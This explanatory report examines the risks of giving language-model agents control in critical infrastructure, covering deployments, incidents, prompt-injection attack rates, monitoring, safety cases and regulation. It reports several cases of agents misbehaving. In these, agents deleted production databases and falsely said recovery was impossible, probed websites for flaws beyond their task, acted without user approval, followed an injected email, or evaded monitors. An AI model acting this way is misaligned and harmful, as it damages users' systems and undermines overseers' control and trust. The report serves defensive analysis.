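Most of the language-model agents that infrastructure operators have publicly described only read records and give advice. A few also make changes, usually within fixed limits. But many of these descriptions are announcements made before the system had run for long, and an operator with a riskier arrangement has little reason to publicise it.

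### Agents in use and on trial

Microsoft has given one of the most detailed accounts, covering the agents that help run its cloud network across hundreds of data centres. According to Malik and colleagues, an agent may read and write in the systems that collect network measurements and in those that corporate and development staff use. It may read the core platform and the network devices but not change them, and it reaches the devices only through an intermediary program. Agents pass repairs to playbooks because they can never connect to a device directly, as human operators can in an emergency.

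The agents carry out about 450 operations a day. At that rate, they would have completed roughly 108,000 in the eight months that Malik and colleagues describe, with no unauthorised writes, although nobody is known to have been trying to hijack them. The agents have permission to write measurements, which engineers use to judge whether the network is healthy. By altering the right records, a hijacked agent might hide a fault or invent one without touching a device.

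Other operators have published less. The Californian power company PG&E announced in November 2024 that staff at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant would use a generative AI tool to search the plant's documents. In July 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that California's grid operator planned to test a tool called Genie on its outage reports. The water company Veolia announced a partnership with the AI company Mistral that year to let plant staff ask about their equipment in ordinary language, and Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud announced an agent that would correct faults in the mobile network. The Wall Street Journal reported that the bank BNY had given dozens of AI "digital employees" their own logins. In January 2026, the UK government and Anthropic announced a pilot of an assistant for job seekers.

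| Operator | What the AI reads | What it proposes | What it changes | Stage when described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Network measurements, device details | Repairs | Some records directly; devices only through playbooks | Production |
| PG&E | Plant documents | Answers to staff | Nothing | Early production |
| California's grid operator | Outage reports | Analysis for engineers | Nothing on the grid | Planned pilot |
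| Veolia | Plant data | Answers to staff | Not specified | Partnership announced |
| Deutsche Telekom | Network performance data | Causes of faults | Network settings, as a corrective action | Announced |
| BNY | Program code, payment instructions | Code patches | Code, once a manager approves | Production |
| UK government | Job seekers' questions | Advice and next steps | Not specified | Planned pilot |

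Several of these systems are borderline agents at best. A tool that only searches documents is close to the ticket summariser, and its safe use at a nuclear plant would give a water utility almost no evidence about the safety of an agent that sets pump speeds. Deutsche Telekom's agent is the closest to one that controls equipment in this way, but we can't tell from an announcement how much it does on its own.

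Operators have given more control to older kinds of machine learning. Besides Google's data centre cooling system, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system control a distillation process at a chemical plant for 35 days in 2022. Neither system reads text, so both are poor precedents for a language-model agent.

Surveys give only a rough idea of how many organisations use agents. In a mid-2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 23% of 1,993 respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of an agent in some part of the business, and another 39% said it was experimenting with agents. The respondents came from many industries, so the figures may not hold for power or water companies. The figures are also more than a year old, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI.

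### Damage without an attacker

In December 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had an outage of one service in one region. The Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. The Decoder reports that a senior AWS employee told the newspaper there had been at least two outages after engineers let an agent resolve a problem without intervening, and that both were small but "entirely foreseeable".

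Amazon rejected this account. It blamed a misconfigured role that granted broader permissions than it should have, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. The only service affected was Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also denied that a second event had affected AWS.

Both accounts can be true, because an agent can choose a destructive action and a misconfigured role can allow it. The misconfigured role matters more to a utility, because the utility can correct permissions but can't correct how the model chooses actions. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

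Smaller companies have lost data in similar ways. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a Replit coding agent had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, then wrongly told him that he couldn't recover it. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) relays a founder's account that, in April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus deleted the company's production database and all its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. A utility that keeps a preset pump schedule for emergencies should store it where the agent has no permission to delete it.

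Agents have also gone beyond their tasks on other people's systems. *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reports findings by the research organisation Transluce that agents probed data providers for security flaws during routine work. Australia disclosed around the same time that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to non-public government information. So an operator can't judge an agent's risk from its assignment alone, because an agent assigned to fetch public data can do much more if it has a general-purpose browser and a skilled model.

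Testing before release doesn't catch everything either. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a small group of its staff a model it had trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added monitoring that covers a whole sequence of actions. A water utility could copy this approach if it ran the first trial where a failure would do little harm.

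These cases don't give a failure rate, because nobody publishes how many similar tasks agents completed without trouble. But they are relevant to the justifications that follow, most of which deal with attackers. Even with a perfect defence against prompt injection, an operator would still need to explain why its agent couldn't delete the wrong database by mistake.

### "The attack rate is low"

Developers often cite measured attack rates when they release an agent more widely. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* explains that improved resistance informed the company's decision to offer its Chrome extension to all Max subscribers. The attack success rate had fallen to about 1%. Anthropic called this a "meaningful risk" and didn't claim to have solved the problem.

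A 1% attack success rate may justify deploying an agent in a browser extension but not in a utility. If a million people use the extension and each person's agent faces one attack a year, attackers would hijack 10,000 agents a year. The developer can compensate many of the victims, and worried users can keep the agent logged out of their bank accounts. A utility that faces one attack has the same 1% chance of its agent being hijacked, but it may be unable to undo the damage or pay for it.

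The number may also come from the wrong test. Anthropic gave its attacker 100 attempts in each test environment, but its 1% rate is the share of attacks that succeeded, not the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. The choice of test matters even more in OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the model failed on about 0.05% of automated attacks that arrived directly through chat. It failed on 27% of the agent attacks in one of OpenAI's tests when the attacker had 15 attempts. A salesperson could truthfully quote either figure, but only the second comes close to the situation of an agent that reads contractors' tickets.

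### "We have layers of defence and patch quickly"

OpenAI has made the fullest case for deploying agents while attacks are still possible. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which concerns its browser agent, the company conceded that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams, which people also live with and keep fighting.

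OpenAI tries to find attacks before criminals do. It trained a language model to hijack the browser agent, rewarding it when an attack worked. The attacking model can test a draft in a simulator, which returns a record of how the agent would reason and act. It can then revise the draft before making its real attempt. In one case, the attacking model placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trains the agent to resist each new type of attack and uses the records to improve its other safeguards.

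This gives OpenAI an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's private reasoning. Willison, the programmer who proposed the dual-model pattern, also likes the company's promise of a rapid response, because a central provider can watch for new attacks across all its users and shorten how long each one works. But he points out that this still leaves the first targets of a new attack exposed.

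The first target of a new attack might be a browser user who ends up with an embarrassing email, but it might also be a water utility that ends up with a burst main, which a patch the next day wouldn't repair. Rapid patching also conflicts with the testing a utility needs. If the vendor changes the model every week and the utility spends two weeks testing each version by attacking a copy of its agent, the utility will never run a version it has finished testing. It could ask the vendor to keep the version fixed, but it would then go without the latest defences.

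There is some evidence that the approach reduces risk without removing it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about nine months after its Atlas post, resists injections much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but some still succeed.

The layers can also weaken. OpenAI monitors Astra whenever customers use it with tools, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes while reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors. This happened mostly in tests that instructed the model to evade them, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security rules overall. These findings are more reassuring about accidents than about hijacks, because an attacker who can give the agent instructions can also tell it to avoid detection.

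Critics of browser agents object to the design itself. The security researcher Charlie Eriksen told Fortune (2025) that ordinary browsers treat the web as untrusted by default, whereas these agents let web content influence what they do, without strong isolation or a clear permission model. In December 2025, Google described plans for a Chrome agent with some of that isolation. The browser limits which sites the agent may read and which it may act on. A second model checks each proposed action against the user's goal without seeing the page's text, so an attacker has less chance of manipulating it. The limit on sites is a form of containment, but a utility should count the second model only as an extra filter.

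By June 2026, the industry's own advice had moved toward limiting what agents can reach and do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) advises against relying on detection alone and recommends setting fixed limits outside the model. The Forum's members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An operator that justifies an agent mainly by its filters is therefore doing less than the filters' own developers recommend.

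### "A person approves" and "the task is low-risk"

OpenAI uses both of these justifications for Dots, its personal agents that keep working after the user closes the chat. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a protected workspace, rules that users can write, and a separate check before a dot acts. Dots also ask for approval before sensitive actions.

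OpenAI offers its personal agents, called Dots, to businesses, and CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists debugging computer systems among their intended uses. Dots aren't sold as a control system for water pumps, but an engineer at a utility could connect one to email, the ticket system and a cloud account in an afternoon. The utility would then have an agent that reads outsiders' text and can change the utility's systems, without any manager having decided to deploy one. To prevent this, a utility needs to control which apps its staff can connect, since a written policy alone is easy to overlook.

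Human approval is usually a setting that somebody can change. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, which covers agents that companies build for their own staff, says that actions that change something need human approval by default, but an agent's author can configure this differently. PYMNTS reports that Kiro also asks for authorisation by default, and AWS still had its outage. An operator's promise that a person approves actions is worth little unless the operator also says who can switch approval off and how anyone else would find out.

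Even when the setting stays on, people approve many harmful requests. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that some users click through approvals without reading them, which could create an "illusion of oversight". The Forum also considers it impractical for people to review every output when several agents work in parallel.

The low-risk argument is stronger when it is based on what the agent can reach. A useful rule of thumb, which the Forum repeats, is to avoid giving one agent all three parts of the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with outsiders. An attacker needs all three to steal data. The ticket summariser meets this rule if it can send its summaries only to the shift engineer.

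The trifecta is a poor test for agents that control physical equipment. An agent that reads tickets and sets pump speeds might pass because it has no private data and no way to contact outsiders, but an attacker could still use it to burst a main. Exposure to untrusted content and the ability to make a dangerous change are enough to create the risk. An operator that calls a task low-risk should therefore be able to name the worst change the agent could make, including changes to records that people rely on.

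### "Customers are responsible for configuration"

Developers can't know how each customer will use an agent, so some division of responsibility is unavoidable. The Frontier Model Forum expects developers to keep working on resistance to prompt injection. It expects deployers to isolate the agent, limit its permissions and monitor its actions, and users to be careful about what access they grant. OpenAI likewise advises Atlas users to stay logged out where possible, check confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad instructions such as telling the agent to review their email and do whatever is needed.

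The advice is sensible, and only the utility knows the safe speed of pump 5. But the AWS outage weakens this argument. Amazon made the agent, ran the cloud it worked on and designed the permission system, and it still blamed the outage on its own misconfigured role. A small water company with two IT staff will probably make more such mistakes. Microsoft lets the team that owns each tool write the rules for it, which cut the median time for a rule change from 5.3 days to 0.8. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on every team knowing enough about security to write good rules.

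A vendor could take on more of the work by shipping the agent with its dangerous permissions off and making customers turn them on one at a time. Customers would still be responsible for their choices, but those who didn't change the settings would have the safe ones. The product would also be less impressive in a demonstration, which may be why vendors don't always do this.

### "Others will do it anyway"

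Competition explains some deployment decisions better than any safety argument does. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* reports that OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 to rival Meta's agent Muse, less than a day after delaying GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Dots run on the existing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was evidently willing to hold back a product in a competitive market, so companies can't claim that competition leaves them no choice.

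The argument is weaker still for a water utility, which usually has no competitors. A bank or telephone company might lose business to a faster rival, but that would only show that an agent is profitable, and profit doesn't reduce the chance of a hijack or the harm one could do. Attackers' use of AI can justify some defensive agents, but not one that schedules maintenance.

Telecom researchers Gajjar and Shah make a related argument from necessity, that 6G networks will be too complex for fixed rules and human judgement to manage. They may be right, but their paper is a proposal for future networks, not a record of one in operation. If the difficulty is making sense of thousands of alarms, an operator could let an agent diagnose faults without letting it change the network.

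### What a buyer can't find out

Developers disclose much more about models than about the products built on them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in early 2026, examined 30 widely used agents. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information about outside tests for 23. Some developers may have published more since.

The kind of information also varies with the kind of agent. OpenAI's own documents are a good illustration because the company sells several.

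| Agent or model | What the company has made public | What a utility would still have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, the underlying model | Attack success rates in general tests | How often do attacks succeed with our tools, our tickets and our instructions? |
| Dots | The types of control, such as custom rules and a separate check | How often does the check miss an attack, and can staff connect a dot to our systems? |
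| Workspace agents | Default approval settings; the data an agent can reach depends on the customer's settings | Which of our agents no longer ask for approval? |
| OpenAI Presence, a managed service for businesses | A general description; details are in each customer's documents | What does it record, who can see that, and will we hear before the model changes? |
| Microsoft's network agents, for comparison | Access rules, blocked requests, eight months of results | What happened when somebody tried to hijack them? |

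Presence is the least visible from outside. OpenAI says it agrees on data access, logging and security with the customer for each deployment, and that the customer's own documents are the definitive source. This is reasonable for the customer, because the details fit its system. But a regulator, a neighbouring utility or a member of the public can't tell from the product's name what a particular Presence agent can do. OpenAI also says the configuration may change as the customer's work changes, so last year's tests might have been run on a differently configured agent.

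Buyers can't easily compare vendors, even when the vendors publish results. The Frontier Model Forum lists the lack of standard benchmarks and attack tests among the field's open problems. Until those exist, a utility will learn more from designing its own test and running it on every candidate than from the vendors' figures. It should also ask each vendor for a record of past incidents, including those without an attacker, and for permission to publish what it finds. If a vendor refuses both requests, the utility should consider that when choosing.

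### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It begins with a main claim, breaks that into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. They are useful for agents because an operator has to show how its justifications fit together. For example, a low attack rate can support the claim that hijacks will be rare, but it isn't evidence that a hijack would be harmless.

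One can use Microsoft's paper to sketch what a safety case would need, though the paper isn't one itself. Suppose the main claim is that a hijacked agent cannot cause a regional outage. The first supporting claim would be that agents can't change network devices directly. The evidence for this is good, since the rules deny such changes and held throughout the eight months.

The second claim would be that no playbook can cause an outage, even when an attacker chooses which one to run. Malik and colleagues report that people review and test the playbooks before use, but to support the claim fully, Microsoft would need to show that those tests covered deliberate misuse. The third claim would be that the agents can't do serious harm with the records they are allowed to change. The paper offers little evidence on this, although Microsoft may have some that it hasn't published. The first claim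 is strong but the other two need more support, which is hard to see from the headline figure of no unauthorised writes in eight months.

No infrastructure operator appears to have published a safety case for a language-model agent, though some may have shown one privately to regulators or insurers. The closest public document may be Anthropic's October 2025 report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work. It sets out claims and evidence much as a safety case does, but it covers only what the model might do of its own accord, not what an attacker might make it do. Among companies with physical systems, the driverless truck developer Aurora has published the framework for its safety case, and it announced in 2025 that it had completed the case before running trucks without drivers in Texas.

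An unsafe system can still have a safety case. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An operator whose agent has run for a year without trouble could easily make the same mistake.

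One remedy is for the operator to pay an outsider to try to refute each claim, and to write down in advance which results would make it withdraw the agent. The operator could publish the main claims and the types of evidence, and show only the regulator the details that would help an attacker, such as the exact limits on each pump.

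## What security agencies and laws require

Security agencies advise infrastructure operators to keep AI agents away from dangerous uses, but operators don't have to follow that advice. Laws in Europe and North America do bind operators and carry large fines, but few mention agents, and none now in force clearly prohibits using one on the grounds that attackers might hijack it.

### The 2025 principles for operational technology

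Nine agencies in seven countries published principles for AI in operational technology (OT) in December 2025. Their firmest statement is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. CISA and its partners define safety as physical safety, so the warning covers a model that decides whether the pressure in a main is dangerous, but not one that decides which spare parts to order.

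For other decisions, the agencies distinguish between advice and control. If an AI system only makes recommendations, staff can review them through their existing process for approving changes. If it controls equipment, problems can escalate before anyone notices, and the model may respond too slowly. The agencies therefore tell operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. They also prefer designs that push data out of the plant's network without giving the AI system a standing connection into it. A data diode is the strictest such design.

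Before any of that, an operator should ask whether it needs AI or whether an established tool would do the job. The agencies give a fictional example of a company that wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company starts by setting targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs, and few false alarms. The only risk the agencies list is that the company might replace equipment too early. Predicting failures is much safer than most of the disputed uses, but a utility could set targets in the same way for an agent that reads tickets.

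Some suppliers now build AI into their equipment, so a utility may acquire it without deciding to. The agencies recommend contracts that require suppliers to disclose AI features, report any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and let the operator switch the features off. They also recommend testing the AI on separate equipment before live use, and logging its actions under its own identity so that investigators can tell them from an engineer's.

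CISA and its partners acknowledge that the tools for checking all this are immature. Most technical standards for AI are written for office systems, and AI may not meet the safety certifications that industrial sites require. The agencies also state that following their document is voluntary.

### The 2026 guidance on agents

In May 2026, six agencies from five countries, including the Australian Cyber Security Centre, gave broader advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They suggest first looking for a lower-risk way to handle repetitive work, which may include dropping low-value work.

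Much of the guidance concerns keeping an agent within its assigned task. Under this guidance, the people who design or run the system, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. A central service checks the agent's permission at every request, because a permission that was right at start-up may be wrong an hour later. Requests to delete logs wait for a person's approval. The operator starts the agent on a narrow task, widens it as evidence accumulates, and removes access after failures.

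Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, the agencies want operators to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". That is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Cutting a utility's electricity bill by a tenth would not count in favour of an agent if staff couldn't contain it or undo what it does.

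The agencies' advice is not entirely consistent. They recommend restricting agents to low-risk tasks, but then explain how to approve high-stakes actions by requiring several agents and a person to agree. They may be allowing for operators who ignore the first recommendation. If the agents share a model, their agreement may add little protection.

The guidance also opens by saying that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, and support mission-critical capabilities. CISA (2026) said something similar when it announced the document. If so, either some operators have gone beyond low-risk tasks, or the agents do modest jobs, such as searching manuals, inside important organisations. The agencies give no figures or named examples to show which is true, but publicly known deployments fit the second explanation better.

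In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to individuals in response to a news report about an assistant that booked gym classes for its user earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval and could not undo this. The harm was trivial, but a maintenance agent that moved another crew's job to get its own pump inspected sooner would make the same kind of mistake.

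### A gate for each use, without a gatekeeper

Together, the two documents set conditions for each use of an agent, depending on the task, but neither requires prompt injection to be solved before deployment. For the water utility, their advice is roughly as follows.

| Use | 2025 principles for OT | 2026 guidance on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise tickets | Acceptable, preferably without a connection into the plant | Acceptable if the tickets contain nothing sensitive |
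| Propose pump speeds | Acceptable if engineers treat proposals like any other change | Doubtful, because the task may not be low-risk |
| Set pump speeds | Limit, unless a person is in the loop | Advised against |
| Set chlorine doses | Advised against | Advised against |

The second row is doubtful because the agencies don't define "low-risk". They recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but let the operator set the cut-off. By David C's worst-case test, the proposing agent is low-risk only if the engineer actually checks its proposals.

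A good score in a vendor's tests would not be enough to meet this condition. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. They don't say who will decide when practices and standards have matured, so each operator has to judge this alone, and an operator who wants the agent will tend to conclude sooner that they have.

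Nobody inspects a utility for compliance with either document or fines it for ignoring them. But after an accident, a court deciding whether the utility was careless, or an insurer deciding whether to pay, might well ask why the utility gave an agent a job that several governments had advised against.

### NIST's work on agents

NIST is working on some of the definitions that the guidance lacks. Its most publicised recent document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which it published with NSA and CISA in October 2026. ("Super intelligence" is now the US agencies' term for AI.) The document lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, although the agencies say deployers may use them too. Townsend (2026) summarises it for security staff in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices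 for Rogue AI Agents*. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the closed environments used for testing models.

The practices deal with "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. A footnote excludes prompt injection, because the agencies count an action as instructed even when the instruction came from an attacker. An agent that changed a pump's speed because of instructions planted in a ticket would therefore not cause a control incident, though it would if it made the same change by its own choice.

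The distinction may help researchers, but utility staff often won't know in the first hour which of the two has happened, so they need one plan that covers both. Several of the practices suit such a plan: limiting the agent to approved network addresses, building a way to cut it off quickly, expecting it to find and exploit misconfigurations, and verifying the containment before switching it back on.

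Existing rules on cyber incidents don't fit hijacked agents well either. The federal definition that NIST uses covers harm to information or systems "without lawful authority", or a breach of security policy, but a hijacked agent that schedules a needless inspection has permission to schedule inspections. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that such definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. NIST's report on a meeting of more than 400 people, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists updated incident guidelines and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as future work.

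Another of those filings, from Princeton, argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, which today's agents don't reach. At 450 operations a day, the rate in Microsoft's network, 99.9% would mean a failure about every two days and 99.999% one about every seven months. Even the higher figure would cover only accidents, not attacks. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that commenters wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

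On 9 November, NIST published a draft of a new edition of its attack taxonomy, written by Vassilev and colleagues. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, and is taking comments until 18 December. A shared vocabulary should make vendors' claims easier to compare, but it won't determine how much risk a utility should accept.

CISA's latest warning is about the AI that attackers use, not the AI that operators run. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that on 3 December the agency described intrusions across government and critical infrastructure and urged tighter access controls and advance authorisation. Tighter access controls would also limit what a hijacked agent could reach.

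### Binding rules compared

Binding rules differ from this advice in that somebody can enforce them. The table covers those most likely to affect an operator.

| Rule | Would it stop a deployment? | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | From December 2027, until the provider meets them | The provider itself, then national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
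| EU network-security directive (NIS2) | Only if an authority orders it | National authorities | For the most important operators, a maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| North American grid standards | Often, inside important control systems | Regional bodies, NERC and, in the US, FERC | In the US, more than $1 million per violation per day |
| US nuclear rules | Yes, if a change to the plant needs approval and doesn't get it | The NRC | Fines, or loss of the licence |
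| US drinking water law | No | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Daily fines for missing assessments |

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include safety components used in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The *Critical Infrastructure* page of the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk explains that failures of such systems could endanger lives and disrupt society. Digital infrastructure includes cloud services and telephone networks, but not payment systems.

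The EU AI Act allows companies to sell and use high-risk systems that meet its conditions. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err. This covers prompt injection, but the word "appropriate" leaves room for residual risk. The Act sets no maximum attack success rate. Article 14 requires that systems be designed so that people can understand, override and stop them, and stay aware that they may trust them too much. Under Article 26, the operator must assign competent people to oversee the system, follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk.

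For the infrastructure category, the provider assesses its own product and declares that it complies, without needing prior approval from an outside body. A national authority may investigate later. The Act therefore relies largely on people who have an interest in going ahead.

Whether an agent counts as a safety component depends largely on its purpose. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely to automate tasks, improve efficiency or optimise performance have no such function. A vendor that sells an agent to cut a utility's electricity bill could argue that the high-risk duties don't apply, even if the agent controls every pump.

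That argument may fail because the definition, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, also covers a component whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. A wrong chlorine dose would do so, and a burst main might. A court might have to decide whether an agent that follows a forged ticket is malfunctioning, since it is doing what it was built to do with the text it was given.

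The Act's definition of a safety component can produce odd results. The original Act lists water pressure monitoring as an example, so a model that only monitors for dangerous pressure may face stricter duties than an agent that controls the pumps to save money. The Act also excludes components intended solely for cyber security. This leaves out defensive agents, even though an agent that can disconnect a utility's servers could cause an outage if attackers hijacked it.

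The European Commission has drafted guidelines to help with such cases. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the category as narrow, because a system must meet several conditions at once. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that human involvement doesn't remove a system from the category, so a utility can't avoid the duties just by having an engineer approve each pump speed. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, so they won't settle disputes.

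None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the amendment took effect six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as some machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

Late standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. Without a standard on robustness or cyber security, providers have little official guidance on what counts as "appropriate" protection against prompt injection.

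The delay also gives operators a reason to install agents before the duties begin. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in use by then, unless their design later changes significantly. A private utility that installs an agent in November 2027 might therefore avoid duties that would apply a month later, at least until a major upgrade. According to datalawgy's *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. This may include agents at some publicly owned water companies.

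One light duty already applies. Operators must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Before the July amendment, they had to ensure that this understanding was sufficient.

### European security duties

The EU's NIS2 directive applies to energy, water, telecoms, cloud and many other operators, usually those with at least 50 staff. It doesn't single out AI agents, but it requires operators to take security measures in proportion to their risks, including access control, supplier security and plans for keeping services running. A utility that ignored prompt injection when it connected an agent to its pumps would probably breach these duties, but one that assessed and contained the risk could go ahead without seeking approval.

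Under NIS2, senior managers must approve an operator's security measures, and national law must allow authorities to hold them liable for failures. Authorities can inspect an operator, order it to fix a weakness and, in serious cases involving the most important operators, seek to have the chief executive temporarily banned from managing. An operator must also send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. A hijack that only costs a crew a few hours of work would not count as significant, so the authority might not learn of an attacker's rehearsals. Many countries were late in writing the directive into national law, and the details vary.

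Banks have their own regulation, DORA, which has applied since January 2025. It requires them to test their systems, report major incidents and manage their dependence on technology suppliers. EU authorities can also oversee suppliers that many financial firms rely on, which gives the authorities a way to notice when a large share of banks use the same agent.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act could in theory come closest to barring agents until prompt injection is solved. From December 2027, suppliers must ensure that the software and connected devices they sell have no "known exploitable vulnerabilities", subject to an assessment of each product's risks. If regulators treated prompt injection as a known vulnerability in every agent, suppliers could hardly sell agents at all. Regulators seem more likely to accept the general weakness if the supplier has contained it, and to act against specific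 flaws that the supplier has left open. The law also covers cloud services only where they form part of a product, so many agents would fall outside it.

### The North American grid

The grid's mandatory cyber security standards, known as NERC CIP, predate AI agents but could block some of them. They apply to equipment whose loss or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. They cover an agent that opens breakers, but not one that summarises a power company's maintenance tickets. An agent that advises control-room staff is harder to classify, because a false recommendation could cause harm just as quickly if staff followed it.

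At the more important sites, a company must keep such equipment inside a defended network boundary, control who can reach it from outside, and authorise changes to its software. These duties are hard to meet with a model that runs in a vendor's cloud and changes every few weeks. A company might meet them with a fixed model on its own computers. Sites that matter less to the grid face lighter duties.

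Auditors check these controls but don't test whether a planted sentence can hijack the agent. A company could pass an audit with an agent that follows every injected instruction, as long as the agent is inside the boundary and the paperwork is in order. Companies do face penalties for violations, however, and in 2019 one power company agreed to pay $10 million for 127 of them.

### Other US rules

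A US water utility faces much weaker rules than a power company. Under a 2018 law, water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including those to electronic systems, and certify to the EPA every five years that they have done so. The law doesn't set security standards or require anyone to approve new software. In 2023, the EPA told states to include cyber security in their regular inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the instruction that October after three states challenged it in court. So no federal rule specifically bars a water utility from connecting a ticket-reading agent to its pumps, although the utility must still supply safe water.

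Requirements vary in other sectors. After a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in 2021, the Transportation Security Administration began ordering major pipeline operators to separate their control systems from their office networks. That separation would make it hard to justify an agent that works across both. In telecoms, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks, then reversed that ruling in November. Banks must tell their regulator about serious computer incidents within 36 hours, and examiners can press them to fix unsafe practices before an incident occurs.

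Nuclear power is the main US sector in which an operator may need a regulator's approval before deploying an AI agent. Plants must protect their safety and security systems from cyber attack, and they need approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for any change that goes beyond their licence. Giving an agent control over a reactor's safety systems would almost certainly require that approval, while adding a tool that only searches documents, like the one at Diablo Canyon, probably would not.

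No regulator appears to have publicly approved or refused the use of a language-model agent to control critical infrastructure. The closest comparison is California's limits on driverless cars, but those cars need permits. Most utilities, banks and cloud providers need no permit to use an agent, so a regulator may first learn of one during an audit or after an accident.

### What state laws ask of model developers

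US state laws on frontier AI apply to the companies that develop the most capable models, not to the utilities that buy them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027.

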